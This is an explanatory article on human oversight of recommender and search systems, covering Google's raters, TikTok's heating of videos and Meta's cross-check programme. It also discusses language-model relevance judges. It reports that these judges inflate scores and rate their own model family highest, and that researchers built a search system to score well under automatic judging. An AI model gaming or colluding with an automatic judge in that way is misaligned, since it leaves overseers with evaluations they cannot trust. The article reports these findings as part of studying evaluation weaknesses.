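# Human oversight of AI recommender systems: where people are placed in the loop and where their oversight fails

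## How recommender systems work and where people are placed in them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person. The items may be videos, news stories, songs, products, posts or job candidates. Today's systems descend from the collaborative filtering programs of the 1990s, which predicted what one person would like from the behaviour of others with similar tastes. Search engines belong to the same family because they also rank items. The company or public body that runs a recommender system is its operator.

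Critics worry that recommender systems spread false or hateful material and show job openings to some groups more than others. Operators and lawmakers often respond by putting a human "in the loop", meaning that a person supplies judgments, approves outputs or corrects them. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, write that the field has widely adopted this idea, "at least nominally", and mainly for accountability. Oversight can be merely nominal because a person can have a role in the system without affecting what it shows.

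### From billions of videos to ten

When a viewer opens a video app, a short list of videos appears almost at once. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), written by a group that includes engineers from several large operators, describes the steps that produce such a list, in a simplified form that many real systems share.

A video recommender chooses from the videos on a service. On an open platform, users upload these without prior review, so human moderators and software remove the ones that break the operator's rules. Far too many remain to examine closely for each viewer, so a fast, rough program called the candidate generator picks a small set that might suit the viewer at that moment. At YouTube, this step cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, a course page for engineers.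 A service may run several generators side by side. The social network X, which published its code in January 2026, combines posts from accounts a user follows with posts that a model finds elsewhere on the platform, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

A slower and more precise model then scores each candidate. The score usually combines predictions of what the viewer will do with other signals, such as the credibility of the source. In its simplest form, for a viewer $u$ and a video $i$:

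$$s(u,i) = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{response } k \mid u,i) + \sum_j v_j \, q_j(i)$$

Here each $P$ is the predicted probability of a response, such as watching to the end or sharing, each $q$ is one of the other signals, and the weights $w$ and $v$ set how much each counts. Suppose one video has a 60% chance of being watched to the end and a 2% chance of being shared, while another has chances of 40% and 10%. If a share counts the same as a full view, the first video scores higher, 0.62 to 0.50. If a share counts five times as much, the second scores higher, 0.90 to 0.70. These numbers are invented, but real weights work the same way, and changing one weight can reorder every feed on the service.

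Engineers call the responses in this formula engagement. Stray and colleagues define it as behaviour that occurs during normal use of a platform and is thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Operators add the other signals because this correlation is imperfect.

The next stage, re-ranking, applies rules to the list as a whole. The rules may drop videos the viewer has disliked, move newer ones up, or prevent five clips on one subject from appearing in a row. Re-ranking can also take the operator's income into account. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on recommender design, lists monetisation alongside diversity and fairness among the aims of re-ranking. The viewer is then shown about ten videos.

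The app then records what the viewer does. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, logs signals including playing time, likes, follows, comments, forwards and dislikes. Its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model on about 18 billion examples a day. Some operators also ask people directly. YouTube has viewers rate videos from one to five stars, counts only videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings that viewers who did not answer would have given.

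Retraining creates a feedback loop because what the system shows users affects the behaviour data it next learns from. When Kuaishou's engineers built their new model, they first trained it on videos the old recommender had selected, so it could only imitate those selections. They had to add a further round of training in which the new model selected videos itself and a separate model scored them.

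That new model, OneRec, also replaces the usual chain of stages by generating recommendations directly. In 2025 it handled about a quarter of the requests in the main parts of Kuaishou's apps. Under the old design, engineers kept adding rules to individual stages, for example to help new videos find an audience, and the rules at different stages conflicted. Now they write such aims into the reward, the score the model is trained to increase. *PLUM* (2025) reports a smaller change at YouTube, which launched a language-model-based system for the candidate stage. If single models spread, people who want to inspect or correct a feed will probably have fewer intermediate lists to examine, and more will depend on whoever writes the reward.

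Search engines work like recommender systems in that they retrieve a broad set of pages and then re-rank them in stages. *Retrieval-as-a-Service* (2026) describes recommendation and advertising as versions of this same retrieval problem. The large difference is that a search user types a query, which makes the results much less personal than a feed. Software that ranks applicants for a recruiter can also retrieve and re-rank in this way, with the job description in place of the query.

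### Four places for a person

Raters work outside the recommendation pipeline. An operator pays them to score a sample of search results or recommendations against written guidelines, and the score is the only thing they can change. YouTube hires outside evaluators for this, trains them on the public guidelines that Google uses for search, and uses their judgments to evaluate and train its systems, according to its *External evaluators and recommendations*.

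Editors and moderators work on the live service. They see individual items, often ones that software or users have flagged, and can remove, demote or promote an item for everybody. Moderators mostly enforce rules about what may stay up, while editors choose what deserves attention. On large platforms, automated systems now make many of the first decisions. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2025) describes a shrinking role for human moderators, who may become involved only after an automated system has acted.

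Users can see and change only their own feeds. A YouTube viewer can delete watch history, choose topics, or press "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" under an unwelcome video. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) noted that these buttons "purportedly" let people correct the system's mistakes, but that researchers knew little about whether they did.

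Professionals who act on a ranked list hold the remaining position, which nobody fills in the video app. A recruiter, for example, sees applicants in the order the software gave them, usually with a score. She can accept or reject each suggestion but cannot alter the model that made it. Rejecting or changing a recommendation is an override. A reviewer is anyone whose job is to check a system's output, such as a moderator, recruiter or doctor.

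None of these people chose the weights. Stray and colleagues point out that those who define a recommender's metrics have considerable influence over what it does. They are mostly engineers and product managers, and discussions of humans in the loop are seldom about them.

### In, on and out of the loop

In common usage, a person "on the loop" watches a running system and steps in only when something seems wrong, while a person "out of the loop" neither contributes to an output nor watches for bad ones. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish being in the loop from being on it by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the process produces no effective output unless that person acts. A human on the loop can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. For example, a person is in the loop if the software must wait for them to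 click "approve", but on the loop if it waits thirty seconds for a veto and then goes ahead.

By this stricter test, hardly anyone is in the loop of a video feed. Kuaishou's recommender must answer more than 400,000 requests a second, each in under half a second, and no staff could approve lists at that rate. People can still intervene, but how much that helps depends largely on when they can do it. A moderator who watches fast-rising videos can remove one before most viewers see it. A team that audits last week's recommendations can only have engineers adjust next week's, which doesn't help people who have already watched. Baum and Laux call these modes synchronous and asynchronous, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people doing such periodic reviews, adopts their terms. Baum and Laux also describe an anticipatory mode, in which someone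 sets limits before the system runs, such as a rule that keeps certain videos out of children's feeds, and revises them based on how the system behaves.

The answer also depends on which process one has in mind. The recruiter is a gate for interview invitations, since nobody gets one without her, but not for the ranking. The software may place an applicant on the ninth page, where no human ever sees the application, even though a human makes every decision about whom to invite.

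### A source of data or a check

"Human in the loop" has a second, more damaging ambiguity. In machine learning, the phrase often means an annotator who labels examples to train a model. In law and management, it tends to mean someone who can stop a bad decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the mixed usage to separate traditions. In aviation, the human must prevent harm; in autonomous weapons, the human must authorise an action; and in machine learning, the human's responses become training material.

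The two roles give a person different powers. When a YouTube rater judges a video misleading, a model learns from that rating and many others, then limits similar videos across the service. The rating alone does not remove the video from anyone's feed. YouTube credits the changes it announced in 2019, which rely on this arrangement, with a 70% fall that year in the time Americans spent on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. (Borderline videos come close to breaking the rules without doing so.) The figure is the company's own and covers the whole package of changes, so it cannot show how much the raters contributed, but it is some evidence that people who supply data can influence what a service recommends.

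Human raters are a weak answer to a demand for accountability, which supposes someone who can notice that a particular output is wrong and do something about it. Kennedy and colleagues find that the human in the loop in recommender systems has usually been a person who evaluates search results or the quality of the underlying data. An operator can therefore truthfully say that humans are in the loop even when nobody can stop a bad recommendation. The two roles overlap when operators use ratings to test a change before launching it, but even then the rater only supplies evidence, and someone else decides whether to launch.

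### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that a person does this effectively only under four conditions. These conditions would apply, for example, to a moderator on the video app whose task is to catch dangerous videos as they begin to spread.

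- **Causal power.** The moderator must be able to make a relevant difference. Watching is not enough, and neither is a "pseudo-option" such as a stop button that does not work. If she can take a video off the trending page while the candidate generators go on fetching it for individual feeds, she has much less power than her screen suggests.
- **Epistemic access.** She must know enough about the risk and about what her actions will do. The video by itself may not tell her this. She may also need to know how fast it is spreading, to whom, and whether copies exist.
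- **Self-control.** She must be able to decide on an action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues count exhaustion against this, and also work so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. A queue of mostly harmless videos is work of that kind.
- **Fitting intentions.** She must want to reduce the risk. If her manager also judges her by total viewing time, she has a reason to leave a popular video alone. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a personnel manager who must both pick the best candidates and correct unfairness in the software's choices.

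Oversight from the other positions fails in different ways. Raters have little influence over any particular feed. Users have some influence over their own feeds but cannot see what the system left out. A recruiter may have full authority over who is interviewed but not know why the software ranked the candidates as it did.

Sterz and colleagues reached these conditions by argument. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of each condition is enough in a given setting. The list can help identify where an arrangement is weak, but it is not a basis for predicting how many bad videos a moderator will catch.

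Human oversight is nominal when a person is formally present but lacks the information, time, authority or motive to change outcomes for the better. It is meaningful when a person can detect bad outputs and change them, and does so often enough to improve results. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), makes a similar distinction between involvement that improves decisions and involvement that is a mere formality. Its example of a formality is the algorithm that Ofqual, the British exams regulator, used to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

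### Two opposite errors

Even a reviewer with every advantage can misjudge when to trust the system. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's recommendation even when it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues explain that good systems encourage this bias because it is rational to focus on other things when a system is nearly always right, and a long run without bad consequences makes this a habit. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a recommendation even when it is right, perhaps because the reviewer distrusts the software or is too confident in their own judgment.

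Both errors matter because review has costs as well as benefits. Say the system is right in a share $a$ of cases. The reviewer leaves a right output alone with probability $k$ and turns a wrong one into a right one with probability $c$. After review, the share of right outcomes is

$$a k + (1-a)c$$

and review improves on the system alone only if $(1-a)c > a(1-k)$. With a system that is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who repairs half of its errors adds five percentage points. She loses all of that if she also spoils one in eighteen of the outputs that were right. The more accurate the system, the less algorithm aversion it takes to make review harmful, and the stronger the pull of automation bias.

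A count of overrides doesn't show which error is occurring. A moderator who never intervenes may be overseeing an excellent system or may have stopped checking it. Telling these apart requires knowing which outputs were right, which is hard for a video feed. A radiologist's reading can be compared with a later biopsy, but a feed has no equivalent test. Kuaishou's engineers, who balance hundreds of competing goals from viewers, creators and the company, concede in the *OneRec Technical Report* that nobody has a clear definition of a good recommendation. Someone has to provide that definition before anyone can count a reviewer's mistakes.

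## Paid raters who judge search and recommendation results

Google's 182-page *General Guidelines* (2025) explains how raters should score web pages and search results. Google once kept the guidelines confidential but decided to publish them because they leaked so often, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026).

Outside vendors employ Google's raters, who numbered about 16,000 in November 2023, according to the company's public overview, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023). Together, the raters spoke more than 80 languages, and about 7,000 of them were in North America. Each rater must pass a test on the guidelines and know the language and customs of the place whose searches they judge.

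### From an idea to a launch

When an engineer proposes a change to the ranking software, Google assigns a sample of perhaps a few hundred searches to a group of raters. In a side-by-side test, each rater sees the results of a search with and without the change, says which set is better and explains why. Raters also score each page in the results on two scales.

The page-quality scale runs from Lowest to Highest and rates the page itself, whatever the search. The rater first works out what the page is for. A page meant to harm or deceive people gets the lowest score. Otherwise, the score depends on how well the page achieves its purpose. For a carrot cake recipe, for example, a rater would look up whether the author has cooking credentials (Sullivan, 2020, *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*). Pages about health, money or safety must meet a stricter standard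 because bad advice there can do serious damage.

Raters use the needs-met scale to judge how well a page fits a search, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. Someone in Anaheim, California, who types "batman" almost certainly wants the superhero, so a page about the Turkish city of Batman fails, even if it would score well on page quality.

Google also tests changes on live traffic. It turns a change on for a small share of people, usually starting at 0.1% or less, and compares their clicks, abandoned searches and time to click with those of a control group. Engineers and data scientists then review all the evidence with legal and privacy specialists and decide whether to launch the change.

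Google has published totals for 2019 (Sullivan), 2022 (repeated in Resoneo's *Google leak*) and 2023 (Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*).

| Year | Quality tests with raters | Side-by-side tests | Live experiments | Launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 383,605 | 62,937 | over 17,000 | over 3,600 |
| 2022 | 894,660 | 148,038 | 13,280 | 4,725 |
| 2023 | 719,326 | 124,942 | 16,871 | 4,781 |

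Live experiments far outnumber launches, but one change can go through several experiments, so the difference is a poor measure of how many ideas fail. The totals also don't show how many changes Google dropped because raters scored them badly.

### Whether ratings affect rankings

Google states on its testing page that ratings "do not directly impact ranking". Sullivan explains that people could never keep up with hundreds of billions of constantly changing pages. However, rater scores are training data for part of the ranking software, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which decided the remedies in the antitrust case United States v. Google on 2 September.

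The passage, on page 154, concerns RankEmbed and its successor RankEmbedBERT, models that match searches to pages by meaning and so can find a good page even when the search lacks certain words. Their two main sources of data are a percentage, redacted in the public version, of 70 days of search logs and the human rater scores that Google uses to measure the quality of its results. In testimony the court cites, Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, called RankEmbedBERT one of the company's "very strong impact things", particularly for rare searches. The court does not say how much of that impact came from the raters. The court ordered Google to share the click and query data behind these models with qualified competitors, but not the rater scores, which the plaintiffs had agreed to leave out.

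Google's statement and the court's can both be true, because ratings work here much as they do at YouTube. The lowest score doesn't move the page that receives it, but Google uses that score and many others to train a model that helps rank pages for other searches, including pages no rater has seen. Google tells its raters that no single rating can directly move a page, and that ratings also improve search engines "by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results". Someone who read only the shorter statement could easily and wrongly conclude that raters have no influence on rankings.

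Using ratings both to train a model and to test it can hide the raters' mistakes. For instance, raters might mark down plain-looking pages written by experts. The model can learn this habit, retraining can spread it, and a test scored by raters with the same habit will not reveal it. Live experiments use different evidence, such as clicks, and may catch some of these errors, although people can click on bad pages too.

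### How often raters agree

A score means little if another rater would have given a different one. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two people would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

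Suppose two raters judge 100 pages. Both call 40 relevant and 30 not relevant. Only the first rater calls another 15 relevant, and only the second calls the remaining 15 relevant. They agree on 70 pages, so $p_o = 0.70$. Each calls 55 pages relevant and 45 not relevant, so raters who judged independently at those rates would agree on a share of $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$. Kappa is therefore $(0.70 - 0.505)/(1 - 0.505)$, or about 0.39, conventionally labeled "fair". Correcting for chance agreement matters most when relevant pages are rare. If both raters reject 88 pages, both accept 2, and each alone accepts 5 of the other 10, they agree 90% of the time, but kappa is only 0.23.

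Researchers usually measure agreement on public test collections, which are sets of searches and pages with human judgments attached. Many come from TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight academics who study search rejudge part of a 2019 TREC collection, with two judging each search. When the choice was between relevant and not relevant, their kappa was 0.28 to 0.31 with the original assessors and 0.34 to 0.47 with each other. On the full four-grade scale, it fell to 0.11–0.19 with the original assessors and 0.19–0.27 with each other.

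These judges were experts, and much of their disagreement came from the searches. Two careful judges read the search "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" differently. One imagined a sibling of someone with cerebral palsy, who wanted to know what lay ahead. The other rejected nearly every page, having imagined a medical reader who already knew the terms and needed only the connection between them. Google's raters have much longer instructions on what a searcher is likely to want, so they may agree more. Human judges can agree more than they did at TREC. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, four human judges reached kappas of 0.55 to 0.73, although on a version of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement.

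Low agreement on single pages has little effect on comparisons between search systems. Parry and colleagues ranked the systems again using the new judgments, and the order barely changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was about 0.88 to 0.90. Differences between raters largely average out over many searches, so ratings are much better evidence about a proposed change to a search engine than about any one page.

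Averaging does not remove errors that all the judges share. The comparison was also least stable for some of the strongest systems, which were built on or trained by large language models. Parry and colleagues also scored their own judges as if they were search systems. The judges reached 0.81 on a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 to 0.80 for the best software. When software scores this close to people, a further gain may only mean that it better fits the preferences of one group of assessors.

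Recommendations are harder to rate than search results because the user hasn't typed a query showing what they want. In 2022, Ustalov and colleagues gave a tutorial for recommender engineers, *Improving Recommender Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, on collecting judgments of ranked recommendations from paid crowd workers. They argued that recommendations learned from behaviour often failed to match people's preferences. Crowd workers can supply preferences quickly, but their preferences may differ from those of the person whose feed it is. Yu, Li and colleagues point out in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) that crowd labels are often unreliable even for search. YouTube partly avoids the problem of differing preferences by having its evaluators judge things that depend much less on who is watching, such as whether a video is misleading.

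### Language models in the rater's place

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so operators have begun to get them from large language models. Microsoft has used models alongside expert human labellers for its search engine, Bing, since late 2022, according to Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*. Microsoft chose the instructions that led the model to produce labels best matching feedback from real searchers. It found that the model could do substantially better than outside human judges, and it regularly compares the model's labels with those of trained assessors.

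Good models agree with assessors about as well as people do, as measured by kappa. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas of 0.42 to 0.50 between a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the TREC assessors, across five years of collections. The kappa for the 2019 collection was 0.50, well above that of the eight academics against the same assessors. This comparison favors the model, because the academics skipped many of the plainly irrelevant pages, which are the easiest to agree on. The model also ranked search systems in nearly the same order as the assessors did, with a tau of 0.85 to 0.95 on one common measure.

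Results vary with the model and the instructions. *TRUE* (2025) reports kappas of roughly 0.20 to 0.45. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) traces much of the variation to how fully the prompt describes what the searcher wants, which also divided the academics. Adding more models may not help much. In *NormasTCU*, models agreed with one another at 0.63 to 0.91 but with people mostly at 0.41 to 0.60. Some of the model pairs were one model with two prompts, but the gap still suggests that a panel of models is a poor substitute for several independent opinions.

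Kappa also doesn't show whether a model grades too high or too low. Yu and colleagues tested four small open models on two TREC collections. On the four-grade scale, the models scored a passage above the human label in 45% to 67% of cases and below it in only 5% to 12%. They rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade, but often rated it somewhat relevant. Their confidence was about the same whether they were right or wrong.

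This last result is a problem for a popular compromise in which the model labels the cases it is confident about and people label the rest. If the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, people will not see many of the worst errors. Some researchers first calibrate the model's confidence against a few human labels, which should help. In another compromise, people corrected labels that a model had suggested. Balog and colleagues report that at TREC in 2024 this had no obvious benefit over using the model's labels uncorrected.

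In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) found that some models accepted too much, while larger and newer ones were too strict. They had models mark passages in Wikipedia articles where people had already highlighted every passage that answered a search. The two sets of passages often differed, especially when the answer was a short stretch of a long article, so a model can give the right label for the wrong reason. Saha and colleagues conclude that models can greatly reduce the human work but cannot replace human assessors. Many of the models in these studies were small or are now old, so current ones may make fewer errors.

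Better models may not solve the circularity that arises when similar models both rank pages and judge the ranking. Balog and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this. They took the top 100 passages that an old keyword method found for each search and sorted them by the human labels to get the ideal order. They then compared this order with the output of ranking software based on language models. On the 2019 collection, the ideal order scored 0.89 under the human labels and the best software scored 0.75. Under a judge built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the ideal order scored 0.86 and the same software scored 0.95. An operator who relied on that judge alone would have rejected the ranking that people rated higher.

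The ideal order is defined by the human labels, including any mistakes in them. The reversal therefore shows that the judge and the ranking software assess relevance similarly to each other and differently from the human assessors, but it doesn't show whose assessments are closer to what searchers want. Meng and colleagues found a problem that is harder to excuse when they used eight ranking models to judge one another and themselves. Each tended to give its highest scores to itself and to models of the same family. RankLLaMA-7B and the larger RankLLaMA-13B each placed itself first and the other second.

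People can exploit an automatic judge. Balog and colleagues describe a search system that researchers built specifically to do well under automatic judging at TREC. It ranked fifth by the automatic scores but 28th when human assessors judged it. In their own experiments, Balog and colleagues also tested whether rewriting passages with one Gemini model would raise the scores that another Gemini model gave them, and it did not.

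### Raters as overseers

Even 16,000 raters see only a small sample of what a search engine shows. If a change produces a dangerous result in one search out of 10,000, a random sample of 300 searches has about a 3% chance of including one of those results. Google handles billions of searches a day, so after a full launch the same fault would appear at least 100,000 times a day. Google can aim its samples at risky subjects, but someone at the company has to suspect the problem first.

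Raters also apply the operator's standard. Google tells them not to rate by personal opinion, which makes scores more consistent and keeps the politics of 16,000 people out of the results. But a rater who thinks the guidelines are wrong about what counts as harmful still has to follow them. Google's engineers aim at the same standard. A speaker in a Google talk quoted by Nozzle, a search analytics company, said that changes to search are often meant to make results fit the guidelines more closely. A high score from raters therefore shows that the engineers have met the company's own standard.

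Raters also cannot stop a launch. They do not learn how Google uses their data, according to Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, a first-hand account. Engineers who doubt a result can look up the individual ratings behind it, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can Drill Into Search Quality Raters Results To Learn More* (2016) reported from a conference. This is sensible because raters make mistakes, but it also lets engineers question a test of their own work.

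Google describes ratings as a way to find out how well its systems work, so it could fairly reply that it never meant them to be an independent control. Ratings suit the purpose Google gives them. Hundreds of comparisons against a common standard are better evidence of whether a change helps most searchers than the opinion of one person with a veto, who would see far fewer cases. Google also states that it launches a change only if it can show that the change makes things better for people, so bad ratings can block a change in practice.

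The reply is a good defence of the rating programme, but it is also a concession that raters are not a check on the company. They would be one only if somebody outside Google chose some of the searches, helped set the standard and saw the scores before the launch.

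## Editors and moderators who change what live feeds show

Some employees of social media companies can change what live feeds show, whereas Google's raters cannot remove a page from search results. These employees can raise, lower or remove an item, or exempt an account from the treatment that other accounts get.

Removal takes an item out of the collection, so the candidate generators can no longer fetch it. Lowering leaves the item in the collection but cuts its score or adds a rule against it at re-ranking. Raising increases the score or adds a rule in the item's favor, and can also add an item to the candidates when no generator would have picked it. An exemption applies after software or a moderator has flagged a post but before the operator imposes any penalty.

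Outsiders see little of this. People can tell when their post has been removed, but if it has been moved down the feed, they may notice only that fewer people are watching. A video that has been moved up looks like any other popular video. Someone who reports a post from an exempt account sees only that the post stays up.

### Raising a video by hand

TikTok fills its For You feed by predicting what each viewer will watch. Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023) reported that employees also picked some videos, a practice called heating inside the company. The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral* says that an employee enters a target number of views for a video and the system delivers them.

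Heated videos made up 1% to 2% of daily views, according to the internal documents described in TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral*. TikTok replied that the videos it promoted in the United States were about 0.002% of those in For You feeds. Both figures could be correct, since the first is a share of views and the second is a share of videos. If both described the same feed, a heated video would get 500 to 1,000 times as many views as an average one.

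TikTok said it used heating to vary what people see and to introduce celebrities and new creators. This is a fair use of human judgment, because a system that learns from past behaviour has little data on a newcomer. But TikTok also used heating to attract influencers and brands it wanted as partners, possibly at the expense of creators it was not courting. Some employees broke company policy by heating their own accounts or their spouses'. Others did it for people they knew, and one such video got more than three million views.

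In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these employees had plenty of causal power but not always fitting intentions. Viewers could not have caught them, because the feed did not show which videos employees had chosen. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating would be a first step. She added that companies sometimes avoid clearer labels because transparency allows for criticism.

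### Reviewing flagged posts

Moderators mostly review posts that may have to come down. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in 2022, describes this work in unusual detail at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Board is an independent body that Meta funds to check its moderation decisions. At the time, Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules on posts. Even with 99% accuracy, it would have made a million mistakes a day.

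People could not check all of those decisions. If one million items were flagged each day and each took one minute to review, the work would fill about 16,700 hours, or 2,080 eight-hour shifts. Covering those shifts every day of the week would take about 2,900 people working five days each, not counting holidays or sick leave. Having a second person review every item would double that number. At Meta's volume, reviewing every item once, for one minute, would take about 208,000 shifts a day.

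Operators therefore have to ration human attention. In 2021 Meta introduced General Secondary Review, in which software selects the posts that most need a second look from those already marked for a penalty. The selection is based on how likely a mistake is, how many people the post will probably reach, how sensitive the topic is, how severe the penalty would be and who posted it. A selected post stays up while it waits for review by a contractor or a member of one of Meta's regional teams. If nobody reviews it within two to four days, Meta carries out the original decision.

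Reviewers in this queue overturned about 80% of the first decisions in early 2022 and about 70% that spring. This is some of the best evidence that human review can change what a feed shows. The reviewers were clearly not just approving the system's decisions, and each override kept up a post that Meta would otherwise have removed or covered with a warning. Software sends these reviewers the decisions most likely to be wrong, so the figures are not an error rate for all of Meta's removals. Some overrides were probably mistakes too, and Meta gave the Oversight Board no evidence that it tracked whether these second decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones.

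Meta penalised posts that timed out in the queue before anyone reviewed them. For example, if reviewers would have cleared 70% of 1,000 such posts, Meta would penalise 700 by mistake. The real share may be lower, since reviewers take the highest-ranked posts first, but the Board thought it highly likely that many mistakes happened this way. It blamed Meta's choice of how many reviewers to provide.

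In a separate case, the Oversight Board described another channel Meta has for correcting mistaken removals after they happen. A late correction helps the author much less because, according to Meta, most people who see a post see it soon after it is posted.

### Accounts with a guaranteed review

General Secondary Review is the newer half of a programme called cross-check. The older half, which dates from 2013, selects content by who posted it. In October 2021, its lists held about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. The lists included politicians, publishers and human rights defenders, but also high-value advertisers, whom Meta listed partly to protect its revenue. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add an account to the lists.

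Under Meta's cross-check program in 2022, when the company's systems flagged a post from a listed account, a regional team reviewed it first. If that team found a violation, the post went to the more senior Early Response Team, which could make exceptions for newsworthy posts. Difficult cases could then go to policy, legal and communications staff, and finally to the company's leaders. A post could go through five reviews, counting the initial flag, and it stayed up throughout.

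| | General Secondary Review | Review of listed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone whose post the software selects | Accounts on Meta's lists |
| Guaranteed a human reviewer | No | Yes |
| If no reviewer gets to the post | Meta applies the penalty after two to four days | The post stays up |
| First decisions overturned | 70% to 80% | 30% to 90%, depending on the period |

The third row matters most under the test Baum and Laux propose. Meta could not remove a listed account's post until a person acted, so that person was in the loop. In the general queue, the penalty went ahead unless a reviewer stopped it in time, so the reviewer was only on the loop.

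The review of listed accounts also ended as soon as any one reviewer found no violation. Suppose, for example, that each reviewer is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. Meta would remove a post that broke no rules only if the regional team and the Early Response Team were both wrong, which would happen 1% of the time. It would leave up a post that broke the rules if either team was wrong, which would happen 19% of the time.

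Meta deliberately favored leaving posts up. It told the Oversight Board that preventing wrongful removals generally mattered more than limiting views of bad posts, because of "the perception of censorship". A majority vote would be more balanced, and Meta uses one for some other posts. With the same imaginary reviewers, a majority vote of three would be wrong 2.8% of the time in each direction, though the improvement would be smaller if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

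Review was also slow. A final decision took more than five days on average, with averages of about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. When the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without consent, people viewed it 56 million times in the day or more before Meta removed it, a delay Meta blamed on a backlog.

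The best argument for the lists is that reviewers' time does more good on large accounts, where a wrongful removal affects many followers. But a post that should have come down also does more harm on a large account, so the size of the following is a reason to review these accounts quickly and not a good reason to leave their worst posts up until they are reviewed.

Meta exempted some accounts entirely from particular rules. It calls these exemptions "technical corrections", and in 2022 they cancelled about a thousand penalties a day without human review. They can be sensible, and Meta gives the example of reputable publishers who post so often that its software wrongly flags them as spammers. In earlier years, however, separate teams had added exemptions without coordinating, until some accounts were exempt from a wide range of rules. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check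 program* reports that an internal review in 2019 found widespread favouritism that was "not publicly defensible".

The programme has improved since the Board's opinion. Meta cut the list of exemptions by 55% and cleared the backlog for listed accounts, according to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. For 90% of the jobs created in the first half of 2023, review and enforcement took 96% less time than in the previous half-year. That would shorten a five-day wait to about five hours, although the other 10% of jobs may include the slowest. Meta also told the Board that it already removed some extremely severe posts before review and would look for more ways to limit harm from posts awaiting review.

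Meta refused the changes that would have let the public see how its cross-check programme operates. It would not mark protected accounts or tell people who report a post that special procedures apply, arguing that both would make the accounts targets and invite abuse of the system. It also declined to publish how many views harmful posts gained while they waited for review. Later, Meta said it could not share how many accounts it was adding to the lists. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* credits the company with addressing bias in cross-check. The Board has seen more than most outsiders, but it never got the full list in 2022. After almost five months of requests, Meta sent it entries without names, and some entries gave neither a country nor a reason for protection.

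### Whose posts get a person's attention

Maroussia Lévesque calls this kind of treatment "analog privilege", a term Kennedy and colleagues use for the concentration of human oversight on high-value accounts. Meta's regional teams had to review listed accounts before spending any time on the general queue. Through cross-check, only about 0.01% of the posts that Meta marked for enforcement reached reviewers who could apply all its rules and exceptions. Meta nevertheless told the public that the same policies applied to everyone.

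The main privilege in cross-check was a guarantee of human review. Meta reported that by late 2021 most of the several thousand cross-check reviews a day already came from the general queue, so ordinary users did get human review, but without a guarantee. Many of the journalists and human rights defenders whom Meta gave as its reason for having the programme had no guarantee either, because Meta had no systematic way to find those in a country who needed protection and relied on staff who knew the region to suggest them.

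Attention also varies by language. A 2022 study of Meta's effects on human rights in Israel and Palestine, by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), found that Meta's systems proactively detected potentially violating posts at a significantly higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier (a program that sorts posts) for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Kennedy and colleagues attribute this to under-resourced human oversight.

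BSR's finding about software also matters for moderators, because software flags much of what they review. Hostile posts in Hebrew were more likely to go unnoticed, and innocent posts by Arabic speakers were probably more likely to be flagged by mistake. Hiring more Hebrew-speaking moderators would have helped only partly, since they would still have needed some way to find the hostile ones.

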